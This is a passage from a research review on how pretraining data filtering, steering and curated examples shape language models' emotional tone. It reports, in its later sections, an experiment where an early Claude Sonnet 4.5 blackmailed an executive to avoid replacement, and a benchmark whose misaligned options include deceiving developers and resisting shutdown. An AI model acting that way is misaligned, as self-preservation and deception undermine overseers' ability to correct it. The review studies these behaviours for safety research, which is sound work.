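With three features in two dimensions, the minimum is 0.5, which the model reaches by spreading the three directions evenly. If it put one direction at right angles to the other two, those two would lie on the same line, and their entanglement would be 1. So a model can represent one feature cleanly by entangling others more. During training, we might expect common features to be represented more cleanly, because errors on them add more to the total loss.

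The researchers tested the idea on a tiny model with 4 dimensions and 12 features. For these numbers the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. The paper treats 0.43 as a minimum for the average feature, but the formula sets that minimum only for the most entangled one. The training data were sequences from three simple repeating processes, each of which supplied four of the features. The researchers made one process rarer than the other two by varying amounts and trained ten models at each level of rarity.

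The common features had an average entanglement of about 0.8, well above the theoretical minimum. The rare features were more entangled, but as the researchers added more examples of them, their entanglement fell sharply and approached the average for the common features.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

The same study then tested whether scarcity makes toxicity harder to control in a more realistic model. The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4, whose word filter removes most obscene pages. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with many abusive posts, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They trained two models at each proportion.

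The researchers reduced toxicity by steering. They found the 30 parts of the network whose activations best separated toxic from harmless text, and shifted those activations away from toxicity while the model wrote. They also tried prompting the model for respectful text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The table compares models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%. Toxicity is the Perspective API score out of 100 for the models' continuations of passages from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Loss is measured on ordinary web text.

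| Method | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

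The 4chan text made the base model more toxic but much easier to steer. Weak steering cut toxicity by two-thirds in the model trained with 4chan text but by only an eighth in the clean model, and the two models had almost the same loss. Even with strong steering, the clean model was more toxic than the weakly steered 4chan model, and its general predictions were damaged more. But strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss to 3.23, the highest in the table, so steering can still damage general predictions when the direction is clearer.

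The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where weak steering reduced toxicity to 20.1 with 4chan text and 24.8 without it. The 4chan text also helped preference training, but it barely helped supervised fine-tuning. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose at higher proportions, though it stayed below the clean model's. With preference training, toxicity fell slightly further at 15%, to 26.9, then rose to 29.3 at 20%.

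To find out why steering worked better, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activations of each part of the network. On average, the classifiers were about 1 percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, and more of them were highly accurate. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that toxicity filtering makes models worse at recognising toxicity. But the researchers measured entanglement only in the tiny model, so reduced overlap is a plausible but undemonstrated explanation for the Olmo results.

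The experiment also has no comparison model trained with the same amount of extra text from a more polite forum. 4chan posts are informal and argumentative as well as toxic, so we can't be sure that the toxic content itself made the model easier to steer.

### Whether emotions are rare enough to be affected

The toxicity results suggest that if a filter makes anger or despair rare in the pretraining data, the base model may express that emotion less often by default but also represent it less clearly. Developers would then find it harder to detect the emotion or to reduce it further without side effects. Steering the model to write more convincing anger in a novel might also distort the rest of the prose.

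However, most emotions are probably much more common in filtered text than toxicity is in C4. Whether this protects them depends on how often a concept has to appear before a model represents it clearly. The most precise estimates come from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, who studied facts such as which city is the capital of which country. For each type of fact, they tested whether a simple formula could replace the model's own computation:

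o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the model's representation of the subject, such as France, o is its representation of the answer, such as Paris, and W and b are the same for every country. They scored each formula by how often they could use it to change the model's answer to a different one of their choice. They also counted how often each subject and its answer appeared together in the training data.

The more often the pairs appeared together, the better the formula worked, with a correlation of 0.82. Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the pairs for a type of fact had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer joint appearances, but three models are too few to be sure.

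By this standard, common emotions should easily survive filtering. Suppose the word "furious" makes up one in every 100,000 tokens of personal writing. The 150 billion tokens of personal writing left in the invented example from the first section would then contain it 1.5 million times. If a further filter removed 99% of those uses, the remaining 15,000 would still be well above all three thresholds, even without counting uses in news reports and novels.

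This reasoning assumes that the number of examples matters, not their share of the training data. Merullo and colleagues support that assumption by finding the same threshold at several points in OLMo's training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. A thousand examples make up about 50 times as large a share of 41 billion tokens as of 2 trillion. If emotions behave like these facts, developers who train on trillions of tokens can filter heavily without losing a clear representation of any common emotion.

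The 4chan experiment, however, suggests that a broad concept such as toxicity needs much more text than a fact does before developers can control it well, perhaps because people can be toxic in so many ways. A 5% share of 4chan text is about 1 billion tokens, which must contain far more than 4,000 toxic statements. Yet doubling the share to 10% made preference training more effective, lowering toxicity from 33.9 to 27.5. Anger and grief are broad concepts too, so a model might represent them clearly enough for researchers to find their vectors and still become easier to steer if it had more examples.

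Google's developers used toxicity classifiers to filter the training data for its Gemma models, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey. Hollowell still found that anger formed the most cohesive family of emotions in the base Gemma model he studied. For the emotions at the family's core, 95% of the ten nearest neighbours also belonged to it, compared with an average of 76% across all emotions. This is weak evidence that the filtering didn't badly blur anger, because there is no unfiltered Gemma for comparison, and a tight family could also mean that the model distinguishes poorly between irritation and rage.

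Entanglement is hard to interpret for emotions. In the same model, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.987, and those for "joyful" and "happy" had a cosine of 0.977. By the definition above, each pair is almost completely entangled. All four words are common, so the overlap comes from their similar meanings rather than from scarcity. To detect an effect of scarcity, researchers would need to measure the overlap between two things that people can easily separate, such as grief and medical language.

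In some cases, such as anger and swearing, filtering might reduce the overlap between a model's representations. Anthropic found that an obscenity was among the five words whose probability the "angry" vector raised most, along with "rage" and "fury". The "calm" vector lowered the probability of the same obscenity more than that of any other word. If a filter removes most pages that contain swearing, the anger that remains in the training data will mostly be polite. A model trained on that data might represent anger and swearing more separately than a model trained on unfiltered data does.

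Filtering is more likely to make particular combinations of emotion and situation rare than to make a whole emotion rare. Anger appears in news reports, history and fiction, so it should remain common in almost any large corpus. First-person accounts by daughters who resent the fathers they are nursing are much rarer, and a strict quality filter could remove most of them. The closest comparison in Merullo and colleagues' study is their rarest kind of fact, which constellation a star belongs to. Each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data. The model still gave the right constellation 84% of the time with a few examples in the prompt, but the simple formula could change its answer only 44% of the time. If rare emotional combinations work the same way, filtering would reduce developers' control over them before it reduced the model's ability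 to write them. The model could still write a daughter's account convincingly from a detailed opening, but developers might have no clear direction for detecting her resentment or adjusting its strength.

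## Experiments that train one model on different kinds of text

A direct way to test how training text affects a model's emotional register is to train copies of one model on different text and compare them. The studies closest to this design used personality tests. The trait nearest to negative emotion on these tests is neuroticism, a tendency to be anxious, tense and easily upset.

### One base model and eleven kinds of text

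Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, trained 11 copies of Meta's base model Llama-3-8B on different parts of the Pile, leaving out sources with known copyright problems. Some copies trained on a single source, such as classic literature or American court opinions, and others on two or three. Each copy saw about 68.6 million tokens, the size of the literature collection, so the amount of text can't explain differences between them.

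The researchers then gave each copy a personality questionnaire of about 1,000 items, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022). Each item is a statement about the model, such as "You worry about things", with five possible answers from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". "Very Accurate" scores 5 if the statement indicates the trait and 1 if it indicates the opposite. The trait score is the average over its items, so 3 is the midpoint. People average 2.80 for neuroticism.

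Wang and colleagues also measured how much sentiment varied from sentence to sentence in a 200,000-token sample of each training text. They expected text with bigger swings between positive and negative to make a model more neurotic.

| Further training text | Sentiment variation | Neuroticism | Spread across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 3.14 | 1.41 |
| Classic literature | 0.244 | 2.75 | 1.15 |
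| Technical forums and code | 0.233 | 2.82 | 1.12 |
| Company emails and technology forums | 0.214 | 2.99 | 1.20 |
| Technology news discussions and code | 0.185 | 2.87 | 1.14 |
| Classic literature and Wikipedia | 0.184 | 3.06 | 1.37 |
| Scientific preprints and mathematics | 0.176 | 2.98 | 1.43 |
| Medical papers and Wikipedia | 0.170 | 3.15 | 1.52 |
| Preprints, philosophy and grant abstracts | 0.168 | 2.82 | 1.39 |
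| Medical papers and grant abstracts | 0.166 | 3.03 | 1.46 |
| Philosophy and court opinions | 0.154 | 2.84 | 1.45 |
| Court opinions | 0.150 | 2.85 | 1.10 |

The results don't fit that expectation. Literature had the most varied sentiment, yet the copy trained on it had the lowest neuroticism score. Court opinions had the least varied sentiment, and training on them also lowered neuroticism. Across the 11 copies, the correlation between sentiment variation and neuroticism is −0.32, opposite to the predicted direction, but this could easily be chance with so few models.

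So the emotion in a corpus doesn't carry over directly into how a model describes itself, and there is no strong reason to expect it to. To predict the text of a novel, a model has to write both a panicking character and the calm narrator who describes him, and a personality questionnaire doesn't specify which of them should answer. The copy trained on literature scored lower on neuroticism, but it may still have become better at writing panic.

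The two copies trained on mixes that included Wikipedia scored highest of the 11 on neuroticism, which is odd if calm text makes a model calmer. These copies also lost the most accuracy on the science and maths questions in MMLU, so the training clearly changed them. This counts against one possible explanation, that Wikipedia changed the model least because its style was already familiar.

### How large the differences are

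The size of the questionnaire gives a rough margin of error. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, put the item pool at 989. If the five traits have equal numbers of items, each has about 198. The standard error of a trait score, meaning its typical error if the items are a random sample of possible questions, is then

SE = σ / √n

where σ is the spread across items and n is the number of items. This gives 0.10 for the original model and 0.08 for the copy trained on literature. The difference between their scores is 0.39, about three times its standard error of 0.13. The falls after court opinions and after technical forums are 2.3 and 2.5 times their standard errors. If some models left items unanswered, the true errors are larger.

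These comparisons all use the same score for the original model, so if that score is too high by chance, every fall looks bigger than it is. The neuroticism scores of the 11 copies have a standard deviation of 0.12, and errors of this size alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.09. The study therefore gives better evidence that further training lowered neuroticism than that the kind of text mattered. A copy trained on a random mixture of the Pile would help to separate these two effects.

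The standard errors also don't include variation between training runs. A second copy trained on the same literature in a different order might score 2.75 or 2.95, and one run per corpus is not enough to tell which is more likely.

### Which property of the text is responsible

Wang and colleagues say their analysis establishes a causal link between the language of the training data and particular personality traits. They controlled which text each copy of the model received, so differences beyond chance would be effects of the text. But the texts differ in subject, period, vocabulary, layout and much else, and the researchers didn't vary any of these separately.

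Their predictions about specific properties of the text also did badly. They expected commands to raise extraversion, a varied vocabulary to raise openness, and long sentences to raise conscientiousness. The mathematical mix had by far the most commands, but the copy trained on it scored slightly below the average of the 11 copies on extraversion. Literature with Wikipedia had the most varied vocabulary and the longest sentences, but the copy trained on it had the third-lowest openness and the lowest conscientiousness. The researchers explain these cases by interactions between properties, suggesting, for example, that long sentences increase conscientiousness only when the vocabulary is repetitive. With five properties and only 11 corpora, researchers can easily find an interaction that fits almost any result.

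They also conclude that advanced procedural reasoning requires emotional stability, because neuroticism correlated at −0.35 with accuracy on hard law questions. With about a dozen models, a correlation would have to reach about ±0.58 to be statistically significant.

### Why questionnaires suit base models badly

A base model may choose an answer because of its position or wording and ignore the statement. Song, Gupta and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to several older base models. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 3.60 for neuroticism with the answers in the usual order and 2.38 with the order reversed. In the usual order, it chose "Very Accurate" for 98.9% of the statements, and it made the same choice when the researchers left the statement blank. Jiang and colleagues had given the same model the same items with a slightly different prompt and got 2.98. These prompt changes moved the score by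 up to 1.22, three times the largest change Wang and colleagues found from training text.

The effect of an answering habit is easy to calculate. If a model pays no attention to the statements, its expected score is

S = 3 + (2q − 1)(a − 3)

where q is the share of items for which agreement indicates the trait, and a is the average answer, from 1 for "Very Inaccurate" to 5 for "Very Accurate". A model that always answers "Very Accurate" scores 3.62 for neuroticism, so q is about 0.655. Always answering "Very Inaccurate" gives 2.38. All the scores in the table above lie between these limits.

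The Llama copies didn't simply repeat one extreme answer, because that would give a spread of about 1.9, but they could still have become less inclined to agree. For this habit alone to explain the 0.39 fall after training on literature, the average answer would have to drop by about 1.3 points. That drop would also lower extraversion by 0.18 and conscientiousness by 0.06, close to the actual falls of 0.17 and 0.06. But it would lower openness by 0.24, and openness fell by only 0.01. A change in answering habits might therefore explain part of the result, though the scores are too imprecise to estimate how much.

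Jiang and colleagues warn that a score near 3, or a wide spread across items, means a model has no clear trait. Choosing among the five answers at random would give an average score of 3 and a spread of 1.41. The original Llama-3-8B scored 3.14 for neuroticism with a spread of 1.41, so it may have had no stable level of the trait for the training to change.

### Popular and sensational tweets

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test of whether low-quality social media posts damage models that have already been through post-training. They continued pretraining four assistant models on Twitter/X posts, using about 1.22 million tokens per dataset, then repeated a short round of assistant training.

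They defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts were short and very popular, and the comparison posts were long and had no likes, replies or shares. For the second, they used GPT-4o mini to classify clickbait, conspiracy theories and boastful lifestyle posts as junk, and accurate or thoughtful posts as high quality.

The personality test, TRAIT, presents concrete situations, and the model chooses what to do in each. Xing and colleagues preferred this to asking the model about itself, because a model can make up those answers. The table shows scores out of 100 for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

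| Trait | Before | Short and popular | Long and unpopular | Low quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 33.5 | 28.7 | 24.2 | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 64.3 | 75.3 | 82.0 | 70.6 |
| Extraversion | 26.4 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 46.4 | 40.0 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 75.7 | 39.7 | 46.1 | 25.8 |

All four datasets lowered the model's neuroticism score. Short, popular posts left it 4.5 points higher than long, unpopular ones did, but posts that GPT-4o mini judged to be low quality left it 4.4 points lower than high-quality posts did. The low-quality posts also made the model more agreeable. Some of them were probably very cheerful, because the definition of low quality included posts that show off holidays and perfect relationships. Quality filters may therefore reject gushing text as well as angry text.

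The model's psychopathy score rose even after training on high-quality posts. All four datasets also made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions, so some of the change in personality may come from weakened safety training rather than from emotions in the posts. The psychopathy score was also unstable, going from 23.5 to 9.3 to 46.1 as the share of low-quality posts rose from 50% to 80% to 100%. The study can't separate the effects of length and popularity on personality, because the researchers reported separate tests of the two only for reasoning, long documents and safety.

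### Test answers and actual behaviour

Even stable answers might not predict what a model writes. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models, including Llama-3-8B, with their post-trained versions. The base models' self-reports varied more when the researchers repeated the questions, and their neuroticism scores were about one standard deviation higher. The researchers then tested whether the self-reports of 12 post-trained models predicted their behaviour in tasks such as gambling with cards or resisting a user's opinion. About 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

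None of those tasks involved emotional writing. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) came closer by measuring the probabilities that eight post-trained models assigned to 520 possible replies to real questions, including requests for personal advice. Earlier research with human raters had linked many of the replies to personality traits. Two questionnaires ranked each model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77, but their correlations with the ranking from the replies were only 0.26 and 0.11. In people, questionnaire results predicted which replies they identified with, so the mismatch probably comes from how models answer questionnaires.

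A lower neuroticism score after training on literature is therefore very weak evidence that a model writes less anxious prose. To measure emotional register, researchers need to examine the model's writing.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have yet trained matched models from scratch with and without each main filter and compared their writing across many emotions. Continuing to train an existing model can't replace this, because a model that has processed trillions of tokens has already learned about anger and grief.

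Every model in such an experiment should have the same design and train on the same number of tokens, sampled from the same pool of web pages where possible. Six datasets would separate the main effects.

| Training data | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Deduplicated web text | Baseline without content filters |
| Web text after a strict toxicity filter | Removing profanity, insults and threats |
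| FineWeb-Edu selection | Favouring educational text |
| DCLM-fasttext selection | Favouring text that resembles helpful answers |
| Random pages with FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats | Changing the mix without choosing the most educational pages |
| One-third synthetic textbooks, two-thirds web text | Adding an assistant's explanatory prose |

To test default tone, readers could label the emotion in the models' continuations of neutral openings and rate their valence and arousal, without knowing which model wrote each text. A classifier could score a larger sample, but it should differ from any classifier used to filter the data.

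To test the range of emotions a model can express when prompted, researchers should give it openings that establish each emotion in varied situations and formats, such as eulogies and text messages. Some openings should cover combinations of emotion and situation that filters are likely to make rare, such as a carer's resentment. Readers would judge how convincing the model's continuations are, with human continuations mixed in for comparison.

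Loss would provide a measure that doesn't depend on readers. For a filtered model F and an unfiltered model U, the useful quantity is

D = [L_F(emotional) − L_U(emotional)] − [L_F(neutral) − L_U(neutral)]

where L is the loss on emotional or neutral writing by the same people. Suppose filtering raises loss by 0.10 on emotional letters and by 0.04 on neutral ones. D is then 0.06, the extra cost for emotional text. Researchers should calculate it separately for each emotion, since an average could hide a large loss for rage.

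Differences in loss can still reflect vocabulary rather than emotion. It would help to compare continuations that use the same words, such as "I'm not relieved you left, I'm angry" and "I'm not angry you left, I'm relieved". After a passage that only one of them fits, a model that follows the emotional situation should assign that one a higher probability. This resembles the probability test that Song, Choi and colleagues used, and it would work for base models too.

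Researchers could also apply personality measures to the continuations. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses a classifier trained on people's stream-of-consciousness essays to score free writing for each trait. This avoids relying on the model to describe itself, though a classifier trained on human essays may score a model's text inaccurately.

Internal measurements might reveal changes that don't show in a model's writing. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) takes directions for personality traits from a base model at different points in its training and adds them to one fixed assistant model. For humour, a small effect appeared by 415 billion tokens. For another trait, directions from 29 billion to 1.25 trillion tokens had no reliable effect, but one from 2.97 trillion tokens had a clear effect. If emotions behave similarly, this method could fail in short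 training runs regardless of what the filter removed.

If D is clearly positive and a filtered model's angry letters are less convincing than the unfiltered model's, the filter has narrowed the model's emotional range. A calmer default tone alone wouldn't show this. Each dataset needs at least three training runs for this comparison, because even thousands of continuations from one model can't show how much results vary between runs.

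Six datasets with three runs each would require 18 models, which is realistic because Longpre and colleagues trained more than that. The pool of web pages would have to be much larger than the training set. With FineWeb-Edu's stricter threshold, it would take a pool of about 1.1 trillion tokens to get 100 billion for training. If the models are as small as those Longpre and colleagues trained, readers might find all of the models' angry letters unconvincing, so loss would probably be the more sensitive measure of range at first, and readers' judgements would become more useful with larger models.

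## Adding chosen examples, and what survives post-training

Developers can also try to change a model's emotional register by adding examples of people handling anger or despair well to the pretraining data, rather than removing angry or despairing writing. The effect on the finished assistant would depend on how much of the examples' influence survives post-training.

### Anthropic's proposal

In its 2026 post on emotion vectors, Anthropic proposed curating pretraining data to include healthy patterns of emotional regulation, such as resilience under pressure, composed empathy, and warmth with appropriate boundaries. Anthropic didn't test the idea, and nobody seems to have published a direct test since.

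An example of resilience has to show the pressure someone is under, so the proposal can conflict with filtering. Suppose a page describes a patient's relative screaming insults at a nurse, who answers him kindly. Readers need the insults to see her composure, but a toxicity filter might delete the whole page because of them. A developer who wanted such examples would have to exempt them from the filter or add them after filtering.

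Anthropic's steering experiments also give a reason not to remove unpleasant emotions altogether. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a company that was about to replace it. The model learned that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair, and it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it. But weakening the "nervous" vector also raised it, perhaps because the model hesitated less. The "angry" vector became active when a user wanted help increasing engagement among young, lower-income people who spent heavily, a request that ought to trouble an assistant. A corpus in which everyone stays calm could therefore be worse than one in which people get nervous or angry for good reasons and respond sensibly.

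### Whether filtering avoids concealment

Anthropic also warns against training a model to suppress emotional expression. Such training may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them, which Anthropic worries could generalise into other kinds of deception.

Filtering before training seems to avoid part of this problem. Post-training that penalises angry replies acts on a model that already represents anger, and the model can avoid the penalty by changing only its wording. Filtering doesn't penalise the model's replies, so it doesn't directly train the model to conceal anger.

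But a filter can still separate what a model represents from what it writes, because it selects text by its surface. Let p be the share of texts by desperate people that show the desperation openly. If the filter keeps a fraction kₒ of the open texts and k_c of the composed ones, the new share is

p′ = pkₒ / (pkₒ + (1 − p)k_c)

With invented values of p = 0.6, kₒ = 0.2 and k_c = 0.6, the share falls from 60% to about 33%. A model trained on the filtered text would learn that desperate people usually write calmly, though it could still infer their desperation from the situation. Someone who monitored only the model's text would miss the desperation, as they would after suppression. But here the model would be imitating reserved people. That is probably less likely to generalise into deception than a learned habit of hiding, though no experiment has compared the two.

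### An experiment on how AI systems behave

The experiment closest to Anthropic's proposal added examples of AI systems behaving well. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI.

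For one model, the researchers removed documents that contained AI terms such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that combined a word like "robot" with a negative word like "kills". This filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents. For two further models, they kept all the web text and added about 1% of synthetic text that showed AI systems behaving well or badly. The synthetic documents included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction passages.

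The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering the model two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would generalise. They gave every model the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

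The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. All columns except the second use the questions that the synthetic documents covered. The last two columns show the models after post-training, first without any standing instruction and then with an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI | Base model | Base model, held-back questions | Post-trained, no instruction | Post-trained, with instruction |
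|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 14% |
| Good examples in a short final stage only | 1% | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The improvement carried over to the held-back questions and largely survived post-training. After post-training, with the standing instruction, the model that had seen good examples throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Filtering reduced the rate by only 6 percentage points at that stage.

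Tice and colleagues conclude that developers can get most of the benefit by adding the examples late. With the standing instruction, adding them only in midtraining gave about 80% of the improvement from adding them throughout training. Without the instruction, it gave only about half. A final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, did better than midtraining in both cases, although it contained about the same amount of synthetic text. The researchers trained only one model per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

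The gap between filtering and adding may come from what the good examples contained. Many of them described an AI system that considered a misaligned action and then rejected it. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in such situations, so it may not have known what was at stake. Filtering out emotional text could cause the same problem, because it also removes examples of furious people calming down. The model that saw bad examples throughout training fits this explanation too, since it behaved better than the unfiltered model after post-training. Similarly, training on 4chan text made a model easier to steer away from toxicity. But adding bad examples only in midtraining did lasting harm. The post-trained model had a misalignment rate of 42%, even with the standing instruction.

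### Why the result may not apply to emotional tone

The same study gives a reason to doubt that good examples of conduct would change a model's emotions. Tice and colleagues also gave their models TRAIT, the personality test based on concrete situations. The base models differed minimally in the five main traits, including neuroticism. They differed more in manipulativeness and psychopathy, and the models given good examples scored lower on both than the unfiltered model. Post-training removed most of the effects on personality. Among the models given good examples, neuroticism stayed moderate after post-training whether or not the researchers had also filtered the text about AI. The researchers suggest that their documents had a fairly narrow effect on general personality.

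Filtering out text about AI also didn't produce a calmer or kinder character. The filtered base model scored worse than the unfiltered one on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, and its scores on the five main personality traits were closer to those random answers would produce. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. If emotional filtering worked the same way, it might leave a model with vague or erratic reactions instead of composed ones.

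The main test also measured choices rather than tone, so a model could refuse to deceive its developers in a warm, curt or panicky reply and get the same score. Anthropic's cheating experiments showed the reverse problem, since a model steered towards desperation sometimes misbehaved while writing calm, methodical prose.

Emotional writing is also much more common than writing about how AI assistants handle dilemmas. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion synthetic tokens to pretraining, which could easily outweigh everything in the rest of their models' training data about an AI deciding whether to resist shutdown. If personal blogs made up the same share of a 500-billion-token corpus as they did of the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled, they would account for about 115 billion tokens. Five billion tokens of exemplary emotional writing would be about 4% of that amount, and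 would probably do little to change what a model learns about how people in general express anger.

A developer could instead write documents about how AI assistants respond to pressure, for example by staying patient when a program keeps failing its tests. Much less existing text would dilute the effect of these documents. They would mainly affect the assistant's default tone, and the model could still learn from the blogs how a furious person writes. This approach is closer to what Tice and colleagues did, but it covers only part of what Anthropic proposed.

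The form of the examples also seems to matter. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of stories in midtraining. One had 5,219 public-domain works rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both did much worse than the documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers suggest that much of the text in stories describes scenery and other characters, and that a small model may not generalise well from everyday kindness to high-stakes choices. They also note that the dilemma documents resembled the test questions more closely.

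Stories might teach emotional tone better than they teach a lesson about shutdown, because the scenery and other characters that dilute the lesson often make a character's grief convincing. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that training on uplifting novels would give an assistant a resilient character.

### Labelling and reframing difficult text

A developer who doesn't want to delete a hostile or despairing page can keep it and label it. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, cite a 2023 study by Korbak and colleagues that conditioned pretraining on human preferences. In this approach, an automatic scorer rates each passage, and the developer places a label c in front of it, such as "good" or "bad". The model then learns to predict each token given the label as well as the earlier text:

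p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

When people use the model, the developer supplies the "good" label. The default tone then resembles the passages labelled good, but the model has also learned to write the others, so labelling doesn't narrow its range as a filter might. The labels could also name emotions, so a novelist could ask for "angry, high intensity". The labels' accuracy would depend on the scorer, which could mistake swearing for hostility, as toxicity filters do.

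For their 2025 SafeLM models, Maini and colleagues filtered web data, rephrased unsafe documents as safer narratives, added examples of refusals and moral education, and tagged harmful text with a special marker, according to Minder and colleagues. Rephrasing is the riskiest of these methods for emotional register because it can remove the writer's voice, as it does with ordinary web pages.

Minder and colleagues' own method leaves the original text intact and adds comments to it. They scored 500 billion tokens of text for safety and kept everything, including the most harmful documents. They then had a language model write first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, on about 10% of the documents, half of them harmful and half benign by volume. In each comment, the model judged the preceding text by a written list of values. After a bitter post about an ex-husband, for example, it might acknowledge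 the writer's hurt but object to her threats.

A marker before each comment signals a change of speaker. The model learns to predict the comment but not the marker, so it shouldn't learn to interrupt an angry letter with a moral reflection on its own. The comments make up only about 0.55% of the training text. A base model trained this way should therefore write angry letters about as well as before and also learn a second, more considered voice. The researchers tested values and safety but didn't measure emotional tone.

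The models had 3 billion parameters and all received the same post-training. On moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted, the model that had seen comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the model without comments. Seeing the comments only in midtraining brought no improvement on these dilemmas, though it was enough for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers. In smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth as much training text, comments throughout pretraining gave an advantage of only about 2 points on the dilemmas, so small experiments may miss this kind of effect.

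The result on moral dilemmas conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that late examples provide much of the benefit, possibly because Tice's documents described situations close to the test questions, while Minder's comments expressed general values. If so, late examples might be enough to teach an assistant to stay patient in a particular situation, such as when its code fails, but a broad change in tone might need examples from the start.

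Minder and colleagues also varied the comments used to train their smaller models. Models trained with third-person comments or neutral summaries of the text followed the list of values about as poorly as a model trained without comments. This suggests that a textbook explaining how people cope with grief may shape an assistant's character less than a first-person account of coping.

In another version, the model read the harmful documents but learned to predict only the comments on them. Most of the improvement in following the values disappeared. Learning to predict difficult text may therefore help a model learn a considered response to it, which is a reason not to filter such text out. But the experiment used one small model, and predicting fewer tokens may have weakened it in other ways.

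### How post-training changes emotion

Hollowell's comparison of Gemma 2 models suggests that post-training leaves a model's map of emotions largely intact, but it can change how strongly each emotion activates. Anthropic reports that post-training made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

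So post-training made this model's emotions more subdued but not more pleasant. If a developer had filled the pretraining data with cheerful examples, post-training could have removed much of that cheerfulness. But a model with a more active "gloomy" vector may still write pleasant replies.

Anthropic found that emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and they may return to the assistant's when the story ends. Post-training could therefore make the assistant more subdued while largely preserving its ability to write an exuberant character.

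The direction of change also differs between models. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Olmo and Qwen to trace the source of distressed replies, and found that post-training amplified distress in Gemma. If the cause was the conversations and preferences that Google used in post-training, a mostly gentle pretraining corpus wouldn't have prevented this.

The study's method would also suit the missing experiment on pretraining filters. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the first emotional word in each assistant reply. The researchers then cut each reply at two points, once after 20 tokens and once where the emotion began, and had the base and post-trained models continue from each cut. They scored only the new text. The early cut tests whether a model introduces distress from a neutral start, which is close to measuring its default tone. The later cut tests whether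 it continues an emotion already begun, which measures part of its reachable range.

Post-trained models appear calmer on questionnaires. Those that Han and colleagues tested scored lower on neuroticism than their base versions and described themselves as more agreeable and much more open. But they also found that prompting a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score sharply without making it noticeably more likely to give in to a user's opinion. Post-training could similarly teach a model to describe itself as calm without changing how it reacts to repeated failure.

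### How easily later training overrides the data

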